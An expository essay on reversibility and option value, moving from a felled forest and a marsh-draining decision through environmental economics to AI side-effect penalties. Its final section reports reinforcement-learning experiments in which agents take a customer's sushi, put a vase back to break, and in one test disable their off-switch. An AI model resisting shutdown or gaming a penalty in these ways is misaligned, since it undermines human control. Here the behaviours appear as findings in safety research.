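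The felling is reversible for the timber company but not for the villagers. The company can pay for seedlings, fences and a forester, and if it sees the forest as a stock of timber, it can get back everything it cares about. The villagers don't own the hillside and couldn't afford to replant it. Most of them will die before the canopy closes, and a new stand of beeches wouldn't be the place where they got married.

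Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, helps to explain the disagreement by looking at how long an act's effects last, what it would cost to revoke the act, and whether anything could substitute for what was lost. Whether something counts as a substitute depends on how much people value a thing's function relative to its strict identity. A young plantation might hold the soil and store water well enough for an engineer, but someone who cares about the old forest itself will not accept it. Once people have settled what would count as a substitute, Verbruggen measures how revocable the act is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. Replanting a cleared hillside might be cheap in the first spring but very expensive after twenty winters of rain have washed the soil away.

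Courts have trouble with this too. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that the repairs available for a loss may not be enough, and that outsiders may never know whether they are. A judge can count the trees the company planted, but has no good way to check whether the villagers have got back what they lost.

Because Pols and Romijn's definition refers to a party's lifetime, the loss of the canopy could be irreversible for a woman of seventy and reversible for her newborn grandson, who may live to see it close again. The definition also leaves unclear how long the lifetime of a village or a government is, and which "effects of the change" count. Since every act has some permanent effects, the definition works only if people say which effects they mean.

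Someone born a century after the felling can walk under a closed canopy and may not know that there used to be hollow trunks or a beetle. She never had the old forest, so she may not feel its absence as a loss, but nobody asked her and she can't make the company pay. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, discusses a much larger case, a proposal to close off the North Sea with two dams, one between France and England and the other between Scotland and Norway. The dams would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas and gradually turn the sea into a freshwater lake. People alive now would get much of the protection, while later generations would inherit the lake and risks of a different kind from flooding.

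Buhr and colleagues quote a maxim from the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III that we should not disturb an ecosystem in such a way that we can't "put it back as it was" if we later wish to. But "we" may refer to three different groups living in different centuries: the people who disturb the ecosystem, those who later regret the disturbance and those who could afford to restore it.

### Filling in the blanks

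None of these definitions is complete, but together they show why anyone who calls an act reversible has to specify all five parts of the earlier definition: feature, agent, time, cost and baseline. When describing the feature, they also have to specify what would count as a substitute. The following example applies the definition to the hillside, using the forest as it stood in the autumn before the felling as the baseline.

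| Feature | Agent | Time | Cost | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed canopy | Company | 100 years | Leaving the land unused | Yes |
| Closed canopy | Company | 30 years | Leaving the land unused | No |
| Closed canopy | Villagers | 100 years | What they can raise between them | No, since they can't buy the land |
| Hollow trunks | Company | 100 years | Any | No |
| Firewood for the village | Company | One year | A few lorry-loads each autumn | Yes |
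| The beetle | Anyone | Any | Any | No, with present techniques |

A different baseline could change some of these answers. If a disease was about to kill the beeches anyway, the company would have much less to put back to match what would have happened without the company.

The schema doesn't show which rows matter most. An official who cares only about flooding might look at the canopy and ignore the beetle. Buhr and colleagues are right that environmental scientists who call a change irreversible are often also saying that it is bad. Listing the rows at least lets people argue openly about which ones matter. If the company announces that its felling was "fully reversible", the villagers can ask which row it means.

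They should also ask whether the company intends to restore the forest. The table shows only what each agent *can* do, and a company that could let the forest grow back may prefer to sell the land for holiday homes. If the villagers want some assurance that the forest will return, they need something like a binding agreement, with money set aside before the felling starts.

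## When is keeping an option open worth the price?

A council that leaves its marsh alone for ten years gives up ten years of rent. Whether keeping the option open is worth the lost rent depends on what the council might learn in the meantime and what it could then do about it. Economists worked out how to calculate this in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) took up a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

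If one choice is irreversible and better information will arrive later, a calculation that leaves out the later choice will undervalue waiting. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

### The marsh in numbers

Suppose draining the marsh yields 10 in each of two decades (the units could be hundreds of thousands of dollars). Leaving it wet yields 6 in the first decade. Its yield in the second depends on how much floodwater it holds back, and is equally likely to be 20 or nothing. The council will learn which from surveys by the end of the first decade. If the council drains the marsh, nobody can restore it.

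Draining the marsh now gives 20. Preserving it for good gives 6 plus the average of 20 and 0, or 16. An official who compares only these two options will recommend draining. But the council could also leave the marsh alone for ten years, read the surveys, and then either keep it for 20 or drain it for 10. That gives 6 now and an average of 15 later, or 21 in total. Being able to choose later adds 5 to the value of leaving the marsh alone, which makes waiting better than draining now.

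The official averaged too early. He replaced the marsh's uncertain yield with its average of 10 and then chose the best use of the land, although the council will be able to choose once it knows the yield. He took the maximum of the two expected values when he should have taken the expected value of the maximum. The expected maximum is never smaller, because choosing the better use in each case can't do worse on average than sticking to one use throughout. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the proof and admits making the same mistake, as generations of other cost-benefit analysts have.

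The council doesn't have to dislike risk to prefer waiting, since waiting yields more on average (21 rather than 20). But the result depends on how much draining would yield later. Suppose the farmers who want the land now will have gone elsewhere in ten years, so that draining it then would yield only 7. Waiting would then give 6 plus the average of 20 and 7, or 19.5, and the council should drain the marsh at once. Being able to choose later is still worth 3.5, because preserving the marsh for good would give only 16, but that is no longer enough to justify waiting.

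Here are the results of that change and a few others, each made on its own.

| What changes | Drain now | Wait, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 21 |
| Draining later yields 7 instead of 10 | 20 | 19.5 |
| The surveys are right only 80% of the time | 20 | 19 |
| The council discounts the second decade at 4% a year | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| Engineers can restore a drained marsh perfectly, for nothing | 25 | 21 |

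The surveys have to be right at least nine times in ten for waiting to be worthwhile, which is a high standard for a survey of floodwater. A discount rate of about 2.3% a year is also enough to make draining the better choice. In the bottom row, the council can drain the marsh for ten years, read the surveys and then flood it again if they turn out well. Giving up the first decade's income makes sense only if draining is irreversible.

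Fisher's model also assumes that people learn simply because time passes. If the council could find out what the marsh does only by draining part of it, waiting would teach it nothing and would be worth 16.

### When the precaution is irreversible too

A firm can use the same reasoning to put off an investment. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) models a firm deciding whether to build a factory before it knows what its product will sell for. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 and earns 100 in its first year, then either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal probability. At 10% interest, the expected earnings are worth 1,100 today, so building now looks like a gain of 100. But if the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises, an option worth about 295 today.

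The numbers would be the same if the firm were buying equipment to clean up its smoke. This weakens the irreversibility effect as a general argument for protecting the environment, because protection often involves sunk costs too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, argues that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Power stations that have to install scrubbers can't get their money back, which is a reason to wait. But pollution can last for decades or centuries, so acting now brings a benefit that won't be available later.

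Suppose the smoke from a factory may be poisoning a marsh, and the council can stop it by paying 10 for a filter. The smoke is equally likely to be harmless or to do permanent damage worth 6 in the first decade and 20 in the second. If the council had to decide once and for all, it would buy the filter, because 10 is less than the expected damage of 13. But suppose it will know in ten years whether the smoke is dangerous. If it waits until then, it can expect 3 of damage in the first decade and has an even chance of having to pay 10 for the filter afterward, so its expected cost is 8, which is less than the 10 it would pay now.

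Here the council should put off the precaution because it may learn more by waiting, even though the marsh never recovers from the first decade's damage. But if dangerous smoke did as much as 14 of damage in that decade, waiting would cost 12 on average, and the council should buy the filter now.

Pindyck studies a more realistic version in which information keeps arriving but never removes the uncertainty. A pollutant builds up and slowly decays, and the damage that each ton does in a year rises or falls at random. At any time, the government can end emissions for good by committing to a fixed cost. In one of Pindyck's examples, emissions are 300,000 tons a year, ending them costs $2 billion, the discount rate is 4% and the pollutant decays at 2% a year. By an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the government should act once each ton does $16 of damage a year. But Pindyck finds that if that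 damage typically moves by about 20% a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32.

The formula multiplies the ordinary threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. In this example γ is 2, so the threshold doubles. If the damage moved by about 40% a year, the threshold would be almost $60. The threshold also depends on how long the pollution lasts. If the pollutant never decayed, the ordinary threshold would drop to about $11 and Pindyck's to about $21, so the government should act earlier under either threshold, but uncertainty would still double it.

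In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always leads to more delay. A government that adopts the policy commits itself to lower emissions permanently, while one that waits a month only allows another month's emissions. This asymmetry depends on assuming that all the policy's costs are sunk. Pindyck thinks environmental policy often involves such commitments, and mentions the American Clean Air Act, but accepts that treating every cost as sunk may be extreme. If the government could drop the policy and stop paying for it as soon as the damage fell, it would have much less reason to wait.

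Saphores and Carr reach a different conclusion about a similar decision. When uncertainty about the environment is small, they find no simple irreversibility effect, because lasting pollution is a reason to act early and sunk investment is a reason to wait. When the uncertainty is large enough, they think the government should cut emissions immediately. So people who cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to act and people who cite it as a reason to wait can each find a respectable model that supports them. They would do better to argue about which costs are sunk.

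### When learning is a reason to do less

The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the 1974 papers dealt with special cases. Still, in the 1990s, people advising governments on climate change commonly thought that the prospect of better science was a reason to make deeper emissions cuts right away, and some economists cited those papers in support.

The marsh is one of these. Surveys are useful only if the council waits, because draining the marsh leaves nothing to decide, so the prospect of a survey can only strengthen the case for waiting. Greenhouse gases are different because a government in 2050 can use good climate science whether earlier governments emitted a lot or a little. It will want to make sharp cuts if the news is bad and can relax if the news is good. Expecting to learn more therefore makes both high and low emissions today look better, and it isn't obvious which gains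 more.

Epstein found a general test. Consider how much an extra ton emitted today lowers the best result that people will be able to achieve later. The answer depends on what they believe about the climate by then. If this loss, averaged over all the beliefs that research might lead them to, is larger than the loss at today's beliefs, then the prospect of learning is a reason to emit less now. If it is smaller, it is a reason to emit more. (Mathematically, the question is whether the marginal value of today's emissions is concave or convex in the probabilities.)

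The test is hard to apply. Epstein derived two conditions, one that would guarantee the irreversibility effect and one that would guarantee its opposite. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither. They give a different condition under which the effect does hold. But in the working-paper version, they also added uncertainty and learning to an existing empirical model of warming, and for most parameter values it was best to cut emissions *less* now if better information was coming.

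Sunk costs can produce the same result. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs the risk of emitting too much now against the risk of buying pollution-control equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. According to Pindyck's summary, Kolstad finds that for a pollutant that never decays, faster learning calls for lower initial emissions if none of the control cost is sunk, as Arrow and Fisher's work would suggest. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning could call for either higher or lower initial emissions.

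Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that whether the irreversibility effect holds depends on people's attitudes to risk, even when precautions involve no sunk costs. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic product over two periods, and scientists report between the periods on how toxic the product is. The damage depends on how much people consume in the second period plus whatever remains in the environment from the first.

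Better research affects first-period consumption in two opposing ways. People will use the product more sensibly once they know the findings, so they can expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. But their later consumption will also vary more with the findings. This makes the future riskier, so people who save more when the future is uncertain will want to consume less now.

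Which of these effects is larger depends on the utility function v, which gives the value people get from each level of consumption c. Economists measure aversion to risk by A = −v″/v′, and the strength of the motive to save against risk, called prudence, by P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues show that better research justifies more caution only if P is at least 2A. In the common case where v′(c) = c^(−γ), γ is relative risk aversion, roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. A is then γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so γ has to be 1 or less. Gollier and colleagues report that published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

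In their numerical example, with γ at 0.5, the best level of first-period consumption fell from 10 to 4 as the research went from useless to moderately informative. It fell below 2 when they added an irreversibility constraint, which stopped people from removing the product from the environment faster than it decayed. With γ at 1, research made no difference unless the constraint was binding. With γ at 2, better research raised consumption when there was no constraint. With the constraint, better research could raise or lower consumption, depending on how good the research already was.

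The constraint itself always favours caution, so Arrow, Fisher and Henry were right about the effect they identified, but it isn't the only one. Gollier and colleagues also thought the constraint would rarely matter for carbon dioxide, because people were unlikely to want to take more of it out of the air than they put in. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2000, because many climate plans rely on doing so. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. It holds, for instance, if information is worth more to people the more flexibility they have, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

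### How much to pay

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turns the theory into advice for regulators, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares at a fixed price. A separate principle for catastrophic harms calls for special precautions against the worst case.

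The council gives up 4 to keep its option open, because the wet marsh yields 6 in the first decade and farming would have yielded 10. In return, it expects 15 in the second decade instead of 10. The option is therefore worth 5, and the council comes out ahead by 1. If draining later yields only 7, the option is worth 3.5, which is less than the 4 given up, so the council shouldn't keep it open.

The 5 and the 1 are easy to confuse, and economists have done so. Fisher argued that the option value in the environmental literature was equivalent to the one in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that they measure different things. The environmental version is the value of learning if the marsh stays wet, which is 21 minus 16. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from leaving it wet when the council expects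 to learn, which is 21 minus 20, so an adviser who told the councillors that they would gain 5 by waiting would be exaggerating fivefold. Fisher's proof works only if the council would have left the marsh alone even without the prospect of a survey, but here the council would have drained it.

Sunstein doesn't suggest that regulators should keep an option open no matter what they give up for it. He accepts that regulation can involve sunk costs and that there may be irreversible losses whether or not regulators act. A ban on a new pesticide might save a species of bee, for example, but cause some farmers to lose their land, and neither loss would be easy to reverse. Irreversibility alone can't settle such cases, so regulators have to ask how large each loss would be, how soon they will know more and what they could still do by then.

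The value of keeping an option open depends on how likely the harm is, but a rough estimate of that probability is often enough. With the original figures, the council should drain the marsh now if the chance that it will prove valuable is below 40%. Above 70%, it should leave the marsh alone even if it had to decide permanently today. The option changes the decision only between 40% and 70%, so the councillors need to know which range the probability falls in, but not the exact figure. If they can't estimate even the range, the theory gives them no way to value the option.

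Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, think that the case for taking precautions while the science is uncertain fits the irreversibility effect but has a weak economic basis overall, because other effects can work against it. That seems a fair verdict on the general rule. But in a particular case where people know roughly what they will learn and how they could use it, the theory can justify paying extra for flexibility and be used to calculate how much. It can't justify always choosing the reversible act. If a farmer offered the council a bonus of 2 to sign a lease this year, draining now would be worth 22 and waiting still only 21, so the council should drain the marsh even though it could never restore it.

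## Can degrees of reversibility be measured?

In the marsh calculations, the council could either undo the draining at no cost or never undo it. Most acts fall between these extremes, and for things people buy and sell, prices can show where. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) measures how reversible a firm's equipment purchase is by dividing the later resale price by the price the firm pays now. A machine that nobody would buy scores 0, and one that resells for its full price scores 1.

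Suppose a firm is considering two machines that cost 100 each. After a year, one will resell for 80 and the other for 20, so they score 0.8 and 0.2. Otherwise they are alike. Each earns 25 in its first year, and by the end of that year the firm will know, whether or not it has bought one, if a machine will go on to earn another 130 or only 30. The two outcomes are equally likely. (The example leaves out interest.)

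If the news is bad, the firm can sell the machine that resells for 80. Buying it therefore brings in 25 plus the average of 130 and 80, or 130, a gain of 30. The firm would keep the other machine after bad news, because it can still earn 30 but would resell for only 20. Buying that one brings in 25 plus the average of 130 and 30, or 105, a gain of 5. The firm could also wait a year and buy only if the news is good. It would lose the first year's earnings but gain 30 half the time, or 15 on average. So it should immediately buy the machine that resells for 80, but wait before buying the other. Buying immediately is better than waiting only if the resale price is above 50.

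A poor resale price makes waiting worthwhile only if the firm can still buy later. If a rival were about to take the only suitable site, the firm would have to buy now or never, and even the machine that resells for 20 would be worth buying for the gain of 5. Abel and colleagues explain this in terms of financial options. A firm that buys a machine acquires a put option, the right to sell it later, and uses up a call option, the right to buy it later. Irreversibility takes away the put option, but the firm holds back because buying would use up the call option.

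The score is easy to misread. For this firm, a machine that scores 0.2 is no better than one that scores 0, because the firm would never sell for less than 30. A score close to 1 can also mislead. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), Abel and Eberly calculate that even when the buying and selling prices differ only slightly, the costs that should guide a firm's decisions are closer to those of complete irreversibility than to those of free resale.

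The resale price also has to be the one the firm could get when it wants to sell. A steelmaker wants to sell a mill when demand for steel is low, which is when other steelmakers don't want to buy one. Its office furniture is easier to sell because firms in other industries can use it. The council might have a problem like the steelmaker's. If floods make it regret draining the marsh, it will have to pay for restoration while it is also repairing roads and houses.

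Prices can measure reversibility for machines because the firm wants only money from them, but prices can't measure how much of their beech forest the villagers could get back.

### What people can still reach

Another approach is to ask what people can still do from each position, without putting a price on the results. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, formalise flexibility for decisions that people make in sequence. They think it helps to explain why people hold cash and put off irreversible investments, and they relate its value to how much people expect to learn. One way to turn this idea into a ranking is to say that a position is at least as flexible as another if, however much people can spend on switching, it lets them reach every later position that the other does. (Some measures of the side effects of artificial agents also depend on what remains reachable.)

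This ranking doesn't require judging how good the later positions are, but it is often inconclusive. Suppose draining the marsh costs 2, building houses on dry land costs 5, and nobody can bring back a drained marsh. The council can then reach the following uses.

| Council can spend | Starting from the marsh | Starting from the drained field | Longer reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marsh | Field | Neither |
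| 2 | Marsh, field | Field | Marsh |
| 5 | Marsh, field | Field, houses | Neither |
| 7 | Marsh, field, houses | Field, houses | Marsh |

The marsh would rank higher than the field only if its list contained everything on the field's list in every row. With 5 to spend, the council can build houses on the field but not on the marsh, so the two positions are unranked, even though draining is permanent. If draining cost nothing, the marsh would rank higher. The council could still rank them by ignoring the cost of draining or by looking only at the row for 7, but then someone has to decide that the other rows don't matter.

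Unranked pairs would be common even if everyone agreed on a budget. Ten possible uses for a piece of land make 1,023 non-empty lists, and one list contains the other in only about 11% of pairs. The share may be higher in practice because real positions aren't random lists, particularly when one position is another with a restriction added.

Krishna and Thursby (1994), in *Flexibility*, found the same thing for whole economies. In general, economies can't be ranked by flexibility, because which one is more flexible depends on the shock and the starting point. One textbook economy, for example, can't adjust its output at all when prices change, but it absorbs extra workers or capital perfectly. But they could rank an economy that lets capital cross its borders above the same economy with that movement blocked, at least for small shocks.

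They also warn against confusing an economy's ability to adjust with how much it has adjusted. An economy that has changed little may be very flexible but never have suffered a serious shock. By the same reasoning, a law that no parliament has repealed may still be easy to repeal.

### Counting options

If neither list contains the other, people can try to put a value on each. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options from which a person will later pick one. In his theory, a set is at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and two sets combined may be better than either alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who must choose now which menu she will order from at a dinner several months away. If she knew she would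 want steak, adding fish to a steak menu would not make it better for her. If she prefers a menu with both to a menu with only one, whichever one it is, she must be unsure what she will want.

Kreps showed that, under weak conditions, such a person behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu x by the formula V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s). For each taste s, she takes the value U of the best dish b on the menu, then adds the results. If steak is worth 3 and fish 1 under one taste, and the reverse under another, a menu with either dish alone scores 4 and a menu with both scores 6. The council's option got its value in much the same way, but the uncertainty was about floodwater.

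The formula gives a complete ranking, but only for one person, because it depends on what that person might come to want. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) instead studied how to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice each set gives. They proved that counting the options is the only method that satisfies three plausible axioms, and they called this method "naive".

Three assumptions are enough to produce the result. A single option gives no freedom of choice, whichever option it is. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone. And adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set gives more freedom. Suppose one town has only a red bus and another has only a train. Nobody in either town has a choice, so the towns tie. If both towns then get a blue bus, they must still tie under the third assumption. So a choice between two buses that differ only in colour gives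 as much freedom as a choice between a bus and a train.

Most people would reject that conclusion. The problem is the assumption about adding the same option to both sets, since the blue bus adds a lot for people who had only a train and almost nothing for people who already had a bus. Near-duplicates could also mislead a council. A developer who wanted to drain the marsh could list wheat, barley, oats and thirty varieties of potato, and claim that the field kept far more options open than the marsh.

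Counting options is also not entirely neutral. Dekel and colleagues point out that someone who always prefers the longer menu satisfies Kreps's axioms, so her choices can be explained by some list of tastes she might have in the future. On one such list, she will want exactly one dish, each dish is equally likely to be the one, and the others will be worthless to her. A passenger with tastes like these would have good reason to care about losing the red bus even if the blue one still ran, but few passengers have them.

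The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe addressed the problem of near-duplicates by measuring a set's diversity. They give a weight to each attribute an option might have, and score a set by the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. If being a bus and being a train each have a weight of 5, and each colour has a weight of 1, then a red bus and a blue bus together score 7, while a blue bus and a green train score 12. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* uses a similar idea of multiple attributes to analyse freedom of choice.

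The measure assumes that someone can list the attributes, that their weights can be added together, and that people agree on the weights. If only colours had weight, the two pairs would tie again. If each vehicle had one unique attribute and all the weights were equal, the measure would be the same as counting. It gives the sensible result for the buses because somebody has already decided that the kind of transport matters more than the paint. This makes it more transparent than a count, since the developer would have to defend a weight for each variety of potato.

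People can sometimes rank sets of options without agreeing on weights. In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), James Foster considers a collection of preferences the chooser might turn out to have, and compares how well each set does under each one. If no preference in the collection depends on a bus's color, a train and a red bus do at least as well as a blue bus and a green bus, although neither pair contains the other. Depending on the collection, Foster's approach can reduce to judging each set by its best option or to counting its options.

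Adding more preferences to the collection reduces the number of sets that can be ranked. If the collection includes every possible preference, one set is sure to do at least as well as another only when it contains the other, because any option it lacks might be the one somebody wants most. People can rank two such sets without knowing what anyone will value. Otherwise, someone has to judge which options matter, or at least which preferences to leave out.

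Even then, the ranking doesn't show how much better the larger set is, and the extra options may be worthless. The larger set can also be worse. Dekel and colleagues allow for people who prefer a shorter menu because they fear temptation, find long menus hard to think through, or gain a strategic advantage by committing themselves. A government that wants its neighbours to believe it has disarmed for good may prefer fewer options for the last of these reasons.

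### Options that nobody has listed

All these methods start from a list of options, and any list drawn up today will leave some out. A council that listed the uses of its marsh in 1950 would not have included selling carbon credits.

Dekel and colleagues' theory, which is meant for people who can't list everything that might happen to them, covers part of this problem. In Kreps's formula, several lists of future tastes can produce the same ranking of menus, so the ranking doesn't show which tastes a person has in mind. Dekel and colleagues add lotteries to the menus, such as a dish that is equally likely to be steak or fish. If the person's future preferences follow expected-utility theory, essentially only one list then fits her choices, and its size measures how uncertain she is about the future.

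But the theory still takes the list of dishes a menu might offer as given. Fish has to be on that list, even if the diner has no idea what could make her want it. *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) goes a little further by describing people who completely overlook a taste that they turn out to have when they choose a dish, which is too late to pick a different menu.

Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, try to account for what a planner has failed to foresee. They take the spread of money outcomes that a plan might produce, stretch it to represent the missing uncertainty, and calculate how much a risk-averse person would pay for the plan. One plan is more flexible than another if the person prefers it whenever the stretch is large enough. Some pairs remain unranked because the preference keeps switching as the stretch grows. Shachter and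 Mandelbaum admit that their assumptions are hard to justify, and think the measure may be most useful for suggesting better plans.

This measure oddly counts draining the marsh as more flexible than waiting, even though the council can't reverse its decision once the marsh is drained. In the original figures, draining yields 20 for certain, while waiting yields either 26 or 16. Waiting is better on average, but as the stretch grows, the comparison comes to depend on the worst outcome, which is 20 for draining and 16 for waiting. Shachter and Mandelbaum accept that a plan can rank first because it does tolerably well whatever happens, and a council might reasonably want such a plan.

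## Reversible compared with what?

Suppose a council is deciding whether to drain a marsh this summer, but a quarry next door has begun pumping out groundwater and the land will be dry enough to plough within a year whatever the council does. Draining the marsh is irreversible compared with the marsh as it is today, but there is almost nothing to undo compared with the dry land the council would have had anyway. The councillors could agree on the feature, agent, time and cost and still disagree about whether the draining is reversible if they use different baselines.

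The most exact work on baselines comes from computer scientists who wanted to stop artificial agents from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. They worked mainly on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its path. Since nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, several groups tried between 2018 and 2021 to write a general penalty for side effects.

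### A penalty for lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured side effects by how much harder it becomes to reach other states of the world. They called the measure relative reachability:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the actual state of the world at time t, s′ₜ is the baseline state, S is the set of all possible states and |S| is the number of them. R(x; y) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a number just below 1. If chance plays a part, R is an expected value. The penalty is the average, over every state s in S, of how much harder s is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, with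 any gain counted as zero. The designer multiplies this penalty by a number β, which sets how much side effects matter, and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

Suppose the council's land can be marsh, field or houses. Draining the marsh takes one step and building houses takes another, nobody can undo either, and γ is 0.9. With today's marsh as the baseline, draining gets a penalty of 0.33, because one of the three states is now out of reach. Building houses then raises the penalty to 0.63, because the field is lost too. If engineers could restore a drained marsh in ten steps, the penalty for draining would be only 0.22. Some earlier methods measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline. That measure, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, gives any permanent change the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

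With the quarry back in the example, the land would be a field next year even without the council's ditches. If that future field is the baseline, draining gets no penalty. If the baseline is today's marsh, the council gets a penalty of 0.33 whether it drains the marsh or does nothing, and it can avoid the penalty only by stopping the quarry.

The formula weights every state equally, so it has the same trouble with near-duplicates as counting options does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from human feedback.

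### Three baselines in three small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. They scored each agent from 0 (the behaviour the test was meant to expose) to 1 (the best possible behaviour).

One of these worlds is a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. A customer at the end of the belt will eat the approaching dish, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. With the *starting-state baseline*, the world as it was when the agent began, the agent took the dish off the belt and scored 0. Nobody can restore the sushi once the customer has eaten it, so the agent had a reason to prevent the meal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

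The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent had no reason to interfere and scored close to 1. But this baseline failed in another world, where a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end. The agent gets a reward for lifting it off. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase is broken in the world where the agent did nothing, so the agent kept receiving a penalty for as long as the vase was whole. Researchers call this behavior *offsetting*. It disappeared when γ was set to exactly 1, because then only permanent losses counted, and lifting a vase off a belt is easy to undo.

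The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the world after each action with the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

In the remaining world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the quickest route, which pushes the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one that leaves the box where the agent can still move it. The following results are for relative reachability with γ below 1.

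| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's dish | Keeps the vase safe | Takes the longer route |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Puts the vase back to break | Takes the longer route |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Keeps the vase safe | Takes the longer route |

With unreachability, the agent pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline the researchers used.

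*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced the stepwise baseline, points out that each baseline involves an assumption about the world. The starting state is a good standard if people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. Inaction is a good standard if the processes already under way were heading somewhere good. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. A conservationist and a quarry owner would probably disagree about the first two assumptions because they have different values.

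### Open doors and off-switches

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, skipping the latest action would no longer save it, so the baseline also contains a broken vase. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing further, both with and without its latest action, and compare the two futures.

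Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that even that isn't always enough. In their example, an agent that has to go to the shop opens the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation penalises the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. From then on the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. They therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, although their earlier paper favoured the stepwise version.

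Turner and colleagues fixed a different problem with *attainable utility preservation*, which replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The penalty for doing a in state s is Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, where Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on goal i from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. The absolute value penalizes the agent for becoming more able to achieve a goal as well as less able. This matters if someone is about to switch the agent off. Staying on closes no possibilities for the agent, so in one test the agent with relative reachability disabled its off-switch. The agent with the new penalty left the switch alone, as long as it could plan several steps ahead.

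That agent passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. The same penalty failed the offsetting test with an inaction baseline, and failed the interference and off-switch tests with a starting-state baseline. The goals on the list didn't have to be sensible, and five chosen at random were enough. But penalising gains may also discourage an agent from making changes that people would welcome.

The future-tasks method is based on the idea that side effects matter because someone may want another job done later in the same place. The agent gets a bonus for still being able to do a range of possible jobs. With only this bonus, it took the sushi in every episode, because some of those jobs might need sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a baseline, under which the agent gets credit for a future job only to the extent that it could also have done that job after following the default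 course. The agent then left the sushi alone, and they proved that in worlds without chance it never has a reason to interfere.

They also tested a bonus for being able to return to the start, which is close to the ordinary advice to prefer reversible actions. It protected a vase when the agent could walk round it. But in the box world, and in puzzles where coins vanish once the agent collects them, no route to the goal was fully reversible. The agent lost the bonus whatever it did, so it had no reason to be careful and pushed boxes where nobody could move them again. Under the future-tasks bonus, the agent went round the boxes in the puzzle the researchers could solve exactly. An approximate version, which they used for a larger puzzle, cut side effects from three per episode to about one.

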